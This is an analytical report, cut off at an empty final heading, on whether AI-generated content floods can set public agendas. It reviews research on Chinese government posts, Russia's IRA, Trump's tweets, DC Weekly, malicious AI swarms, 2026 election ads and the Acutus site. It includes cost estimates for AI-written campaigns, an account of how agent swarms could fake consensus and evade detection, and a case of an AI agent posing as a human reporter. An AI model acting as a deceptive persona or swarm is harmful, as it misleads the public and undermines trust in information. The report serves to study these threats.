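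Good timing could help a flood of AI-generated media bury a risk. If the flood only has to keep the risk out of the news during the week of a vote, it can work without changing anyone's mind. But people would still be worried afterwards, and one serious accident could bring the subject back.

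## What did earlier saturation campaigns achieve?

The best-studied saturation campaigns published a great deal and sometimes changed what people or journalists talked about, but there is little evidence that they changed which issues the public thought most important. These three outcomes are easy to confuse. Activity is the amount a campaign publishes. A change of topic means that posts, searches or news stories move to another subject, perhaps only for a day. A change in public priorities means that people rank issues differently in polls. Researchers have measured activity far more thoroughly than changes in priorities.

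### China's government-made posts

*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) found that people posting online for the Chinese government hardly argued at all. Journalists and academics had believed for years that the government paid these writers to argue its case. They became known as the 50-cent party, after a rumoured fee of 50 Chinese cents (about $0.08) a post.

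The evidence came from a leak in December 2014, when an anonymous blogger released two years of emails to and from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 468,000 people in Jiangxi province. Government workers had emailed copies of their posts to the office to show that they had done their assignments. Researchers extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. Workers at more than 200 government agencies had written 99.3% of them, and the researchers found no sign that the writers were paid per post or that posting was automated.

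Coders then sorted a random sample of 200 posts by hand and found none that taunted foreign countries or argued about a controversial subject. Across the whole archive, about 80% of posts were cheerleading, such as thanks to revolutionary martyrs or declarations of love for China. Another 14% praised the government or made suggestions on uncontroversial matters such as housing. Internet users had accused other people of belonging to the 50-cent party, but 65% of those people's posts taunted foreigners or argued, so the accusers seem to have been looking for the wrong kind of post.

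To see whether other districts did the same, King and colleagues looked for accounts that had commented on or forwarded a county government's posts and had ten followers or fewer, as many of the leaked accounts did. In a random sample of 100 counties, 64% of these accounts' posts were cheerleading and 4% were argument. The researchers also messaged account holders privately, posing as ordinary users, and asked whether they had experience of "public opinion guidance", the official term for the work. Among those who replied, 59% of the suspected government writers said they did, compared with 57% of the writers known from the leak and 19% of people chosen at random. Only 6.5% replied, but the similar answers from suspected and known government writers support the method used to find the suspected accounts.

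King and colleagues' estimate of 448 million posts a year is a better guide to the rough scale than to the exact number. The archive held 30,215 posts from a single year and covered 202 of the 1,031 accounts in the district that seemed to exist only for this work. They multiplied by 1,031/202 to get about 154,000 posts, or 0.53 per internet user, then applied that rate to Jiangxi province and scaled up to China's 618 million internet users. The calculation uses about 20 million internet users for Jiangxi at one step and 14.7 million at the next. Using either figure at both steps would give about 328 million posts. The estimate also assumes that the rest of China resembles one district, which King and colleagues acknowledge has an unusually rich revolutionary history.

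By that estimate, 212 million of the posts went to commercial social media sites and the rest to government websites. Commercial sites carried about 80 billion posts a year, so the government wrote about one in 380 of them. The paper's figure of one in 178 seems to count the full 448 million posts, including those on government websites. Nobody knows how many people read the posts on either type of site.

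The timing of the posts suggests they were a response to unrest or the fear of it. Zhanggong's workers wrote more than 18,000 posts around the Qingming festival in April 2013, when people honour the dead and officials worry about protests. After riots in Shanshan, in Xinjiang, Zhanggong district sent out an email at 5:30 p.m. pointing to popular posts about Xinjiang. By 8 p.m. it had reported to the city government that it had created hundreds of posts, on subjects such as local economic development. Workers wrote another 3,500 posts after a railway explosion in Urumqi in 2014. The propaganda office instructed them to "promote unity and stability through positive publicity".

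King and colleagues inferred that the government wanted to change the subject whenever people might gather in the streets. Arguing with critics tends to prolong an argument, whereas changing the subject may end it. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because some bursts coincided with holidays and party meetings that a propaganda office might have celebrated anyway.

At 212 million posts a year, the government added about 580,000 a day to roughly 220 million on commercial sites. Even if it posted ten times as much on one day, its share of the national total would be only about 2.6%. Its share of a single comment thread or one city's forum could be far higher, and that may be where distraction matters most to a local official. The study is strong evidence of the posting and indirect evidence of an attempt to change the topic, but the researchers could not measure how distracting the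 posts were and did not measure public priorities.

### Flooding as censorship

One of the three researchers, Margaret Roberts, treats flooding as a form of censorship in the book *Censored* (2018). *Using the president's tweets to understand political diversion* (Lewandowsky, Jetter and Ecker, 2020) summarizes her view that flooding interferes with the audience, whereas traditional censorship interferes with writers and broadcasters. The unwelcome material stays available, but fewer people notice it.

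In August 2014, an earthquake killed and injured thousands of people in China's Yunnan province. Within hours, Chinese media were full of stories about an internet celebrity's apparent confession to gambling and prostitution. The Chinese Red Cross implored the public to ignore the scandal. Lewandowsky and colleagues describe the coverage as a concerted government effort to distract people from poor disaster preparation. This effort changed the topic of the news itself, which is a bigger achievement than adding posts to social media, and it depended on the government's influence over news organisations.

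King and colleagues point to evidence that censorship angers people. Flooding discussion with cheerful posts has a clear advantage over deletion because it lets a government steer discussion while deleting less. But the Chinese government uses both methods, so it is hard to say what the posts achieve alone.

The power to delete posts can greatly reduce the amount of material needed to bury a subject. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts, 100 of them about a protest. Adding 1,000 posts about other subjects cuts the protest's share from 10% to 5%. Deleting 50 of the protest posts instead cuts it to 5.3%, and doing both cuts it to 2.6%. Deleting 50 posts therefore has nearly the same effect as writing 1,000. Foreign governments and companies usually cannot delete anything on the platforms they try to flood, so they need far more material.

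### Russia's Internet Research Agency in 2016

The Internet Research Agency (IRA), a Russian organisation with close links to the government, ran social media accounts that posed as Americans. New Knowledge's *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* describes this multi-year campaign as one of three forms of Russian interference in the 2016 US election. The others were attempts to hack voting systems and the theft and leaking of Democratic Party data. American investigators concluded that the IRA wanted to help Donald Trump and deepen divisions among voters.

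Facebook later said that 126 million of its users could have seen Russian content over two years, and Twitter counted 288 million views in two and a half months. Many of those views were by the same people, and neither figure shows how views were spread across the population or what else people were seeing.

For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues used a survey that interviewed 1,496 American Twitter users several times between April 2016 and that year's presidential election. They also collected the 1.2 billion posts that could have appeared in these users' feeds over eight months and matched them against Twitter's list of the agency's accounts. This shows which posts a person could have seen, but not which ones they read.

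About 63% of respondents had at least one IRA post in their feeds, which implies some 32 million American users. But 1% of respondents, or about 15 people, accounted for 70% of exposures, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the campaign, the average feed had about 4 IRA posts a day, while the median feed had none. The average feed also had 106 posts a day from national news organisations and 35 from politicians, so IRA posts were less than 3% of the posts from these three sources.

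Strong Republicans, the voters Trump least needed to win over, had about nine times as many IRA posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Most people did not follow the IRA's accounts, and by election day 75% to 80% of exposures came through retweets by ordinary users.

Respondents placed themselves and the two candidates on scales from 0 to 100 for eight issues, such as a wall on the Mexican border. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful link between exposure and changes in people's positions, in how far apart they thought the candidates were, or in how they voted. For 17 of 18 measures of opinion and polarisation, they could rule out a link larger than 0.2 standard deviations. If answers on a scale had a standard deviation of 30 points, that limit would be 6 points, so a small effect remains possible. The estimated change in votes for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with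 a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

The study covered only Twitter and could not randomly assign people to see Russian posts. Its main limitation for agenda-setting is that it measured where people stood on issues, not how important the issues were to them, so the null result is evidence about persuasion. The exposure figures are better evidence about salience, because a campaign that supplies under 3% of the political posts in an average feed, and none in the median feed, has little chance of changing what the public as a whole sees as urgent. Even the experiment on X, which changed people's whole feeds, moved their priorities only slightly.

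Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign may have had its largest effect by convincing Americans that it had worked. Years of news coverage and official investigations made Russian interference a public issue. If they are right, most of the campaign's effect came through journalists and investigators, whose work drew attention to Russian interference rather than to the subjects the fake accounts had promoted.

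### Fake local newsfeeds

Part of the Russian operation looks like a deliberate attempt at agenda-setting. *Inauthentic Newsfeeds and Agenda Setting in a Coordinated Inauthentic Information Operation*, by Ehrett, Linvill and colleagues, examines 38 IRA accounts that posed as local news services for 36 American cities. The accounts mostly reposted genuine headlines from local newspapers and television stations, often with links to the originals. Accounts of this type produced 26% of the IRA's English-language tweets in 2016.

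The researchers tested whether the accounts passed on the news in the same proportions as their sources. They hand-labelled 1,000 tweets by whether each showed a society in unrest, for example through crime, threats to a racial or religious group, or failing institutions. They trained a program on these labels and applied it to 268,000 IRA tweets and 1.13 million tweets from the outlets that the accounts had copied. They compared tweets from the same city and month, so a violent month in one city could not by itself explain a difference.

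Over 13 months, IRA tweets had 34% higher odds of showing unrest than the source tweets. The odds were about 10% higher until August 2016, when the gap jumped to 100%. After that, the IRA's share of tweets about unrest was about 14 percentage points higher than its sources'. The accounts overplayed crime and threats to particular groups the most, and over the whole period they underplayed accidents and natural disasters. They also posted less in total after August, which suggests that the operators were leaving out harmless stories rather than adding alarming ones.

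A fact-checker would have trouble catching this because the headlines were real. It also shows that a campaign can give a distorted picture of a city by omission, without a large volume of posts. Ehrett and colleagues did not test whether the accounts' followers came to see crime as more important. They also found no clear pattern of heavier distortion in swing states, so it is uncertain how carefully the operators chose their audiences.

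The newsfeeds followed the news by design, since all their stories came from other sources. There is some evidence that IRA accounts also influenced the news. Of 33 major American news outlets, 32 embedded at least one IRA tweet in a story during or after the 2016 election, in 116 articles in total. Eady and colleagues could not count how often people saw IRA posts this way. But a journalist who quotes a tweet may already have chosen the subject and be looking for a colourful opinion about it, so the embedded tweets don't show that the accounts determined what the news was about. And 116 articles is a tiny number for 33 outlets covering a presidential election and its aftermath.

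### A president's tweets

One prominent account may change the news more than thousands of obscure ones. Lewandowsky and colleagues tested whether President Trump's tweets drew *The New York Times* and ABC's evening news away from Robert Mueller's investigation of Russian interference. They covered the 731 days from Trump's inauguration in January 2017 and estimated two links, shown here without their control variables:

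*T*ₜ = *αC*ₜ

*C*ₜ = *βT*ₜ₋₁

*C* is the number of news items on day *t* that mentioned Russia or Mueller, and *T* is the number of times Trump's tweets mentioned China, jobs or immigration, three of his favourite subjects. If Trump responded to bad news by changing the subject, *α* should be positive. If this worked, *β* should be negative, because more of these tweets on one day would mean less coverage of the investigation the next day.

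Both results were in the expected direction. Each extra ABC headline about the investigation was associated with 0.2 more mentions of the three subjects on the same day, and each extra mention with about 0.4 fewer *Times* items about the investigation the next day. Coverage of Brexit, which posed no threat to Trump, showed neither pattern. In a wider test of 1,485 pairs of words from the tweets, coverage of subjects such as football and gardening almost never showed both patterns. Coverage of the investigation showed both about 40 times as often, though for the *Times* this was still only about 1% of pairs.

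Lewandowsky and colleagues are much more confident in the first link than in the second, the fall in coverage. The fall narrowly missed the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance for each outlet alone but met it for the average of the two. When they estimated both links at once and used each day's tweets to predict the next day's coverage, none of the estimates of the fall were statistically significant.

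They also see unmeasured causes as the largest threat to a causal interpretation. Suppose a president announces new tariffs on China on a Monday and tweets about them all day. On Tuesday, newspapers report the tariffs and have less space for the investigation. The tweets would seem to have reduced coverage of it, but the tariffs would have done so even without the tweets. The models account for the week, longer trends and coverage on earlier days, but they cannot account for every event of this kind. The results also cannot show whether Trump meant to distract anyone, or whether other outlets behaved like these two.

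Minute-by-minute timing removes some of this doubt. Marques Pereira compared cable news coverage in the minutes before and after Trump's tweets and found that the channels responded within minutes, whether or not a tweet seemed related to other news at the time. Separate events are unlikely to have repeatedly changed coverage at exactly those moments. This is good evidence that tweets put subjects into the news, but it does not establish that they pushed other subjects out.

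There is less evidence about the public. In late 2016, Trump repeatedly criticised the cast of a Broadway play on Twitter, around the time news emerged of a $25 million settlement of lawsuits against Trump University. Google searches showed far more interest in the play. The tweets may have drawn attention away from the settlement, but a row between a president-elect and a group of actors might have attracted more attention than a legal settlement anyway. Curiosity about the row also did not necessarily change how important voters considered theatre or fraud.

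### Long campaigns on health and safety

Public health is a better test of the effects of years of repetition, though researchers in the field often measure behaviour or policy instead of public priorities. Coverage of drunk driving in the early 1980s had a lasting effect on the policy agenda, but the stories were about real deaths and came from established news organisations, so they are only a loose guide to what a flood of AI-generated posts could do.

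A campaign can change health behavior without changing which issues people consider important. Research that Lewandowsky and colleagues cite found lower uptake of the HPV vaccine, which protects against a virus that can cause cancer, where more misinformation about it spread on Twitter. The link remained after the researchers accounted for other social and economic differences. Parents who already distrusted the vaccine may have both shared the misinformation and refused the injection, so it is uncertain whether the misinformation lowered uptake. Even if the posts did change some parents' decisions, those parents need not have become more likely to name vaccination when surveys ask for the country's most important problem.

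The clearest change in public priorities after sustained coverage is still the rise in concern about crime in Texas in the early 1990s, but that coverage came from newspapers rather than a campaign.

### Why the results differed

| Case | Activity | Change of topic | Change in public priorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese government posts | Roughly 330 to 450 million posts a year | Likely aim, judging by the timing | No measure |
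| IRA accounts on Twitter | 4 posts a day in the average feed in the last month, none in the median feed | Fake newsfeeds overplayed unrest | No measure; no detectable change in opinions |
| Trump's tweets | About 49,000 tweets by February 2020 | Cable news responded within minutes; weaker evidence of less Mueller coverage | No measure |
| Texas crime coverage | Two and a half years of newspaper stories | More crime news while crime was falling | Large rise, in step with coverage |

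These cases differ in too many ways to show which factor mattered most, but volume alone explains little. The largest campaign, China's, has no measured effect on the public, while a single account changed cable news within minutes.

One difference is that Chinese officials had more control over the channel. They could post on government websites, delete what they disliked and influence the press, while the IRA had to operate on platforms owned by American companies, which eventually closed its accounts. A campaign against an AI company or regulator in a democracy would also depend on platforms it didn't control, unless the platform's owner took part.

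Pickup by trusted media seems to matter even more. In the experiment with American news outlets, a few extra articles got thousands of people to post. Journalists covered Trump's tweets because a president wrote them, and would have ignored the same words from a stranger. The IRA's operators seem to have understood the value of a trusted source, since they reused local newspapers' headlines instead of writing their own.

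The time a campaign needs depends on its aim. Zhanggong's workers only had to fill the hours or days in which a riot might spread. Changing what people name as the country's main problem probably takes much longer, as it did in Texas. The IRA posted for years, but its fake newsfeeds began heavily distorting the news only in August 2016, about three months before the election.

A campaign also spreads more easily when it fits what its audience already believes, but that can limit what it changes. IRA posts mostly reached strong Republicans, who passed them on and had little reason to change their votes. The same fit might be more useful for agenda-setting. If people already worry about crime, a steady supply of local crime stories could keep it at the top of their minds. Similarly, most Americans are already uneasy about AI, so a campaign would need only to remind them of one risk, not change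 their opinion.

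## Would AI-generated floods work better than earlier ones?

AI makes a flood far cheaper to write and harder to spot, but there is little evidence that it gets a flood more attention. Writing capacity rarely limited earlier campaigns. The Chinese government and Russia's Internet Research Agency (IRA) both published a great deal, with no known effect on public priorities. AI would make the biggest difference if it helped campaigns reach more people, repeat their messages or get news coverage.

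### What 100,000 posts would cost

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. A 60-word post takes about 80 tokens, and the instructions for it might take another 200. Generating 100,000 posts would therefore take 20 million input tokens for the instructions and 8 million output tokens for the posts. At an assumed price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, that would cost $100 + $200 = $300. Prices vary widely between models, but even at ten times those rates the posts would cost $3,000.

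People would take much longer than AI to write this many posts. At three minutes a post, 100,000 posts take 5,000 hours, which costs $20,000 at an assumed wage of $4 an hour. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* puts the output of the Internet Research Agency (IRA) at almost 1,000 pieces a week from a team of 400 at its height. At that rate, 100,000 pieces would take nearly two years. But that count must leave out much of what the agency published, because researchers have since analysed 268,000 tweets from its fake local newsfeeds alone.

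The posts still have to reach people. A thousand accounts posting ten times a day could publish all 100,000 posts in ten days. If fake accounts cost $1 each, they would add $1,000, though accounts with a convincing history would probably cost more. At the advertising price assumed earlier, $10 per thousand views, buying 10 million views would cost $100,000.

| Cost | Human writers | AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
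| Writing 100,000 posts | $20,000 | $300 |
| 1,000 accounts | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total without advertising | $21,000 | $1,300 |
| 10 million bought views | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total with advertising | $121,000 | $101,300 |

AI cuts the cost of the flood by 94% if the operator relies on free distribution, but by only 16% if the operator buys views. The prices behind these figures are rough guesses, but the saving will be much smaller with bought views whenever they cost much more than writing the content. Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* likewise argues that AI makes misinformation cheaper to create but no cheaper to distribute. AI therefore helps most with floods that rely on free distribution, which have the least certain audience.

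### How much AI-written material people see

AI-written text is spreading faster than before, mostly on websites few people visit. Visokay and colleagues estimate that its share of web pages rose by 8.1 percentage points a year between January 2025 and August 2026, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years. Nearly four-fifths of the growth since late 2021 came from the least-linked sites, such as those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

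In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found a much lower share, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026. They reported the share that one detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' mistakes. This probably explains part of the gap. Old pages also lower the figure, since more than a third of pages published after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 showed signs of AI writing.

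For new articles the share is higher still. Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* found that AI had mainly written about half of the English-language articles published in early 2026, a share that had barely moved for a year. Graphite advises companies on getting traffic from search engines. It suspects that publishers stopped expanding their use of AI because the articles did badly in search results, which it examined in Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*

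| What researchers counted | When | AI-written share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New English-language articles (Graphite) | Early 2026 | 50% |
| All web pages (Visokay and colleagues) | August 2026 | 24% |
| Articles that ChatGPT cited (Graphite) | 2025 | 18% |
| Articles in Google's first two pages of results (Graphite) | June 2025 | 14% |
| Articles that Google ranked first (Graphite) | June 2025 | 7% |

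The gap between the 50% and the 14% exaggerates how badly AI articles do in search, since search results include articles from before ChatGPT. AI-written articles may also rank low because they tend to appear on obscure sites, in which case the same text could rank higher on a well-known site. The search figures are more than a year old and come from a detector that wrongly flags about 4% of human articles as AI-written.

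A flood has a better chance of working on social media. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) compared kinds of misleading posts by dividing each kind's share of viral posts, the top 1% by engagement, by its share of all posts. A score of 1 means the two shares are equal. AI-generated images scored 1.56 and AI-generated videos 1.25, while real pictures with false captions scored 0.91. This suggests that AI images get more attention than mislabelled photographs, an older and simpler form of deception. The comparison covers only misinformation, so it cannot show whether AI-made posts go viral more often than ordinary ones.

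### A propaganda site before and after AI

The best evidence from a real campaign concerns DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) collected 22,889 of its articles from April to November 2023. Until September 20, the site copied stories almost word for word, mainly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. It then used OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite stories from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because some articles included stray notes from the model, such as a statement that it had favoured Republicans as instructed.

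After the site switched to AI, its daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. Wack and colleagues based that earlier level on the busier part of the period before the switch, because the site had slowed down in the final two months. They could not rule out other changes at the operation, such as new staff or money. Copying was already almost free, so AI probably helped mainly by letting the operators use ordinary news stories and give each one the slant they wanted.

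To measure breadth, the researchers used a program to estimate how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics, then calculated the entropy of those shares. Entropy is zero when an article covers only one topic and rises as its content spreads over more. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures how many topics a typical article mixed, so the wider range of source outlets is more direct evidence that the site as a whole became broader.

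The site's own agenda also changed. A classifier scored articles from 0 to 1 on whether they mentioned guns, and the average score rose from 0.29 in June to 0.69 in October. The average score for crime rose from 0.61 to 0.83. The increases remained after the researchers accounted for coverage of the wars in Ukraine and Israel. The operators may have wanted more crime stories, or the change of sources may have brought them in by accident.

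In a survey experiment, 880 Americans read articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten the site had published before the switch and ten it published after. Reading articles from either period made people more likely to agree with the articles' main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible in both periods. GPT-3 was far weaker than current models, so a site like this could probably publish better articles now.

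These results don't show how many people visited DC Weekly or which issues they came to consider important. The operation's greatest known success was a false story that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated it. Wack and colleagues think the everyday articles mainly served to make such stories look like the work of a real newspaper. The volume of articles helped a few planted stories pass as news, which is different from filling people's feeds.

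### What propagandists in Taiwan and India wanted from AI

People who fight or make propaganda describe similar benefits. For *Generative Propaganda* (2025), Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around their 2024 elections. The interviewees in Taiwan were mostly fact-checkers, journalists and officials, while those in India also included influencers and political consultants. Both groups had expected deepfakes, realistic fake recordings meant to deceive, but saw relatively few. Indian consultants often made the use of AI obvious, for example by making a candidate look like a cartoon, because a disguised fake could bring a lawsuit or ruin their reputation.

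In Taiwan, the larger worry was distortion: efforts to amplify some stories and distract from others. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, called this "crowding out" and compared it to overloading a website with fake traffic. Tang's account directly describes agenda-setting by volume, but it covers only what officials feared and saw and doesn't show what voters came to prioritise.

AI helped by rewording the same message many times, which made fact-checkers less likely to notice a paid campaign. It also turned text into video, which is harder to search and trace. Its translations avoided a long-standing warning sign in Taiwan, mistakes in converting the mainland's simplified Chinese characters into Taiwan's traditional ones.

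AI's ability to reword posts may matter most for public priorities. In an experiment cited by Daepp and colleagues, people were more likely to mistake varied AI-written posts for a real consensus than identical copied ones. Indian operators still paid people to publish the posts because labour was cheap. The interviews date from 2023 and 2024, and an AI agent could now do much of that work.

### Swarms of agents

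Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that AI agents could overcome the limits of human-run campaigns. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of these personas. The swarm could test many versions of a message, spread the ones that did best and remain in a community for years.

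They warn most about false consensus. Agents would join separate communities, raise the same concern in each community's own style and like one another's posts. Members would see several seemingly independent people with the same worry, and since people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, some would adopt the concern and pass it on. If so, a swarm would be better suited to agenda-setting than a simple flood. The 2017 hashtag experiment suggested that people respond to the number of different sources they see, and a swarm could provide many sources to a chosen group without publishing much.

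Schroeder and colleagues attribute the Internet Research Agency's narrow audience on Twitter partly to the cost and slow pace of human work. But most users did not follow the agency's accounts, and cheaper writing would not change that. AI agents that gained followers in many communities might reach a wider audience, if platforms did not detect them first.

Schroeder and colleagues say these harms depend on how platforms rank content and moderate accounts. *Generative propaganda* and the Indian interviews document human operators using AI as a tool, which falls well short of a swarm. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) finds that the components of a swarm already exist in some form, but that nobody has yet proved that fully autonomous networks are widely used. A successful swarm would be hard to identify, so the lack of confirmed cases is only modestly reassuring.

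### Why sceptics expect little change

Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, think fears about AI and elections are overblown. They argue that a flood of AI misinformation would do harm only if AI helped producers of false content more than producers of reliable content, and if the false content then got people's attention and influenced them. They regard attention as the main bottleneck, because voters already see more political messages than they can take in and one more makes little difference.

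Simon and Altay also argue that demand matters more than supply. People who consume a lot of misinformation tend to look for it because it suits their views, and the internet already offers plenty. Most people rely on a few trusted sources for news, so anonymous websites have little chance to confuse them. Simon and Altay accept that AI content might have more effect where there is little other information, but doubt that it would have more effect there than false content written by people.

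Simon and Altay's evidence on repetition is a useful check on the swarm argument. In one American experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. Few floods could reach anyone that many times. However, the experiment measured voting, and most of the research they draw on also concerns opinions and votes, not priorities.

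Their points about persuasion and demand for falsehoods therefore matter less here than their point about reach, since even an accurate flood that persuades nobody needs an audience to set the agenda. The importance of trust is somewhere in between, because the experiments that most clearly made viewers see an issue as more important used network television news, which they had reason to trust.

### The 2026 elections

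The American midterms put far more AI-generated political content in front of voters than any earlier election. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, reported that this spending was more than 3,000 times that of the 2024 cycle, and that Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90% of the ads. The multiple is so large mainly because the 2024 figure was under about $62,000. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, reported that just over 200 AI-made ads had been identified by late October.

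Campaigns had the means to produce a flood of thousands of videos, but they seem instead to have spent $187 million on getting a couple of hundred ads seen, though the two figures may not cover the same ads.

The ads apparently did not decide the results. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. Republicans, whose side had bought most of the AI ads, did badly across the country. This fits Simon and Altay's expectations, but it is weak evidence, because Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes and Republicans might have done worse without their ads. After the vote, Bode and Groome (2026), in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*, still listed the technology's effectiveness as an open question.

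The ads also did not make AI itself a leading issue. In a poll described by Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. It is unknown whether the ads raised the importance of the subjects they covered.

British fact checks point to a further limit. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (Cunliffe-Jones, O'Leary and colleagues, 2026) examined 112 false or misleading items, published between January 2025 and March 2026, in which AI had a confirmed or suspected role. People saw the items tens of millions of times, but the researchers judged that 59% had little or no potential for real consequences, in 24 cases because too few people believed them. Apart from some conspiracy theories, their subjects closely matched those in the mainstream news.

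That match suggests that much AI-generated disinformation follows the news agenda instead of setting it. But fact-checkers may also prefer claims about subjects already in the news, which would produce the same pattern. An item that nobody believed could still have reminded millions of people of its subject, and an assessment of harm from false beliefs would miss that effect.

### Would people tune out?

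If people grew tired of AI-generated content and stopped looking at it, a flood would lose its audience. Much of the worry concerns AI slop. In *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem*, Weedon, François and Ponak (2026) found no agreed definition of slop but describe it as material that feels low-effort, repetitive or hollow. They warn that too much information can damage people's trust and judgement, but note that some viewers enjoy content that others dismiss as slop.

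The evidence on fatigue is indirect and conflicting. People say in surveys that slop worries them, and labels disclosing AI-generated content reduced engagement with posts on TikTok. But in *AI writing on social media is associated with greater engagement and productivity*, Wu, Ng and colleagues (2026) found no such drop on LinkedIn, where the posts they studied had no AI labels. They scored 995,629 posts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing, then compared posts by the same author. Each 0.1 increase in the score was associated with 1.5% more reactions and comments. If that held across the whole scale, a post written entirely by AI would get about 16% more than one written entirely by its author.

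Most of the difference came from the posts being longer and having fewer links, so AI seems to have helped mainly by producing the kind of post that already does well on LinkedIn. People who increased their use of AI also posted 10.7% more often in the second half of the period, while those whose use hardly changed posted 5.7% less often. They all wrote under their own names to an existing audience, and the heaviest users of AI rarely wrote about politics. The results are therefore weak evidence of how readers would treat thousands of strangers posting about data centres.

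Together, these findings suggest that people turn away from AI-made content more when they recognise it as AI-made. Better models could therefore delay fatigue by making such content harder to recognise. But fatigue could set in sooner if people came to doubt every unfamiliar account, including real ones.

Both sides of the dispute over swarms expect some shift toward known sources. Simon and Altay think that a flood of AI content may make authentic content more valuable. Schroeder and colleagues expect users and ranking systems to rely more on follower counts, verification badges and existing fame, which would concentrate attention on celebrities, politicians and major brands. This shift would make a flood from anonymous accounts less effective and give more influence to anyone who already had a large audience. It might still help an operator bury a subject discussed mainly on open forums,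 because users who left would stop hearing about it there.

Relying on known sources protects readers only if those sources keep fabricated material out. In an audit that Visokay and colleagues cite, about 9% of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025 showed signs of AI use, mostly in small local papers. That includes legitimate uses, but it means an editor may not find an AI-written submission unusual. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and had tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that legitimate outlets published some of them. A hundred stories is very few for a flood, but each one an editor accepted reached readers who trusted the outlet.

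## Who has tried to flood the debate about AI, and with what result?

Chinese operators, the owners of spam pages and at least one anonymous news site have used AI to mass-produce content about AI policy. The Chinese posts and the news site reached almost nobody. The largest known campaigns in the AI debate instead used paid influencers and advertising, and many of the ads never mentioned AI.

Many of those who exposed these campaigns have a stake in the debate. OpenAI, which needs data centres to run its models, exposed fake accounts that attacked data centres. The Midas Project, which campaigns against OpenAI, exposed a news site that attacked critics of the AI industry. Their evidence can still be sound, but it is more convincing when someone with different interests has checked it.

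### The Wire by Acutus

In April 2026, a reporter called Michael Chen emailed Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, to ask for comment for an article about an AI bill in Tennessee. The email already gave the article's full title and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded it to Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project. In *The reporters at this news site are AI bots*, Johnston (2026) concluded that Chen was almost certainly an AI agent working for The Wire by Acutus, an anonymous news site that launched on December 29, 2025. Chen had also written to the campaign group PauseAI in February about an article on "escalating anti-AI radicalism", according to PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates*.

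AI wrote most of the site. Johnston ran all 94 articles through the detector Pangram, which labelled 69% as fully AI-generated, 28% as partly AI-generated and three articles as human-written. Even if Pangram wrongly flagged 1% of human-written articles, it would mislabel only about one of the 94. The site's public code supports the result, since it included a button for generating a draft and a field for questions that an "AI interviewer" should ask.

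Human checking seems to have been minimal. An automated review tool had marked 42 of the 94 articles as needing revision, and the site published them anyway. For a typical article, 44 seconds passed between the first and last corrections, and the site published it ten seconds later.

Acutus published 94 articles in 116 days, less than one a day, while the Pravda network averaged almost 10,000 a day. Only about 14 of the Acutus articles (15%) were about AI. The rest covered subjects such as Senate races, pharmacy reform and cryptocurrency. The articles on AI criticised states that regulated it, cast doubt on Anthropic and blamed journalists and activists for violence against OpenAI. Acutus was therefore an imitation newspaper rather than a flood, and AI mainly let somebody run it without reporters.

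To distribute the articles more widely, the operators let other publishers reprint them for free and allowed AI companies' web crawlers to read the site, which could have put its articles into chatbots' answers. Neither step is known to have worked. Johnston found only four posts on X that linked to the site, all from fairly obscure accounts, and Google searches returned almost nothing beyond the site. Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026) also reports that the site had almost no traffic.

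A fake newsroom can affect people even without readers. Joseph Fuller, a Harvard Business School professor, answered questions from Acutus and then promoted the resulting article on LinkedIn, which attached a real expert's name to the AI reporter's work and put it in front of his followers. Another article concerned John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who had suggested on a podcast that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks of AI. Acutus emailed clients of Sherman's video production firm to ask whether they intended to keep working with it, which could have lost him business even if nobody read the article.

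### Who was behind Acutus?

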